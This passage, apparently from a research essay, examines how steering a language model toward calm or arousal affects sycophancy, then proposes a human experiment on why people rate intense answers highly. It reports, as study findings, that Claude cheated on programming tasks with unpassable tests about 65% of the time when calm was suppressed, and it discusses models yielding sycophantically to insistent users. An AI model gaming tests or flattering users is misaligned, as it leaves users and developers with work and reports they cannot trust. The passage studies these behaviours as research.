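The two studies may not conflict. Sun and colleagues' arousal direction leaves valence almost unchanged, whereas "calm" on Russell's circle is about as high in pleasantness as it is low in arousal. Suppose both pleasantness and arousal increase sycophancy. Steering toward calm would then increase sycophancy if pleasantness mattered about as much as arousal or more. Steering toward happy or loving would increase it too. Anger and fear are unpleasant but high in arousal, so steering toward them could raise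 or lower sycophancy, which is what Sofroniew and colleagues found.

Some of Sun and colleagues' results support this explanation. On political opinions, making the model less pleasant cut sycophancy from 78% to 47%, more than lowering arousal did. But on the questions about language research, making it more pleasant also reduced sycophancy, from 97% to 85%, which the explanation doesn't predict. The studies also used different models and different tests, and choosing an option on a questionnaire is not much like giving in to a user who keeps insisting. Steering Claude along an arousal direction that leaves valence unchanged, and running both kinds of test, would help settle the question.

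Calm has other effects that developers would want. On programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, Claude cheated about 65% of the time when researchers suppressed calm and about 10% of the time when they strongly increased it. Developers who want a less excitable chatbot therefore shouldn't assume that its other behaviours will all improve or all worsen.

### An experiment that could tell the accounts apart

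Matched rewrites can isolate the effect of tone, and delayed ratings can show whether people stand by their first reaction. An experiment that combined them would need questions where advice has a result within a week and bad advice does no harm. For example, someone might ask how to learn thirty Spanish words by next Friday. Sound advice would be to practise for a few minutes every day, and flawed advice would be to do all the practice in one long session. A quiz at the end of the week would measure the result.

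A language model would write a calm and an intense version of each piece of advice. Human checkers would confirm that the calm and intense versions differed in arousal but matched in pleasantness, length and content. The experimenters would assign each participant at random to one of the four versions. Participants would immediately rate how sound the advice was, how much they enjoyed it and whether they wanted more answers like it.

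A week later, after the quiz, the raters would answer the same questions again. Half would see the original answer and half only a plain summary of its advice, to distinguish forgetting the tone from no longer liking it. Everyone would get the same payment for the second rating, so that those who had enjoyed the answer most would not be the only ones to return.

The main accounts of why people favour intensity predict different results.

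| Account | Ratings at once | Ratings a week later |
|---|---|---|
| People mistake excitement for quality | Intense answers score higher, even for soundness | The lead disappears |
| Excitement makes answers better | Intense answers score higher | The lead remains, and their readers practised more or still want that tone |
| Lively answers merely tend to have better content | Tone makes no difference | Tone makes no difference |
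| Arousal strengthens liking and disliking alike | Intensity helps sound advice and hurts flawed advice | Both effects fade |
| Excitement hides flaws | Intensity helps flawed advice more than sound advice | Flawed advice loses most among people who read the intense version |

More than one account could be partly true. For example, intense answers might lead by six points at first and by two a week later. On average, people would keep about a third of their initial preference, so a developer could reduce the reward for intensity by two thirds instead of removing it. If people who reread the intense answer still enjoyed it but no longer thought it sounder, the developer would have a reason to keep the tone and correct only the ratings of soundness.

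If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20 points, the experiment would need about 1,400 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point effect of tone. Detecting a three-point difference between tone's effect on sound advice and its effect on flawed advice would take about four times as many. A developer with millions of users could easily recruit them.

An experiment that gave each person one answer couldn't show what happens when every answer is excited. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, users found the friendlier chatbots less engaging only after weeks of use, so a longer experiment would have to give each participant answers in the same tone for at least a month.
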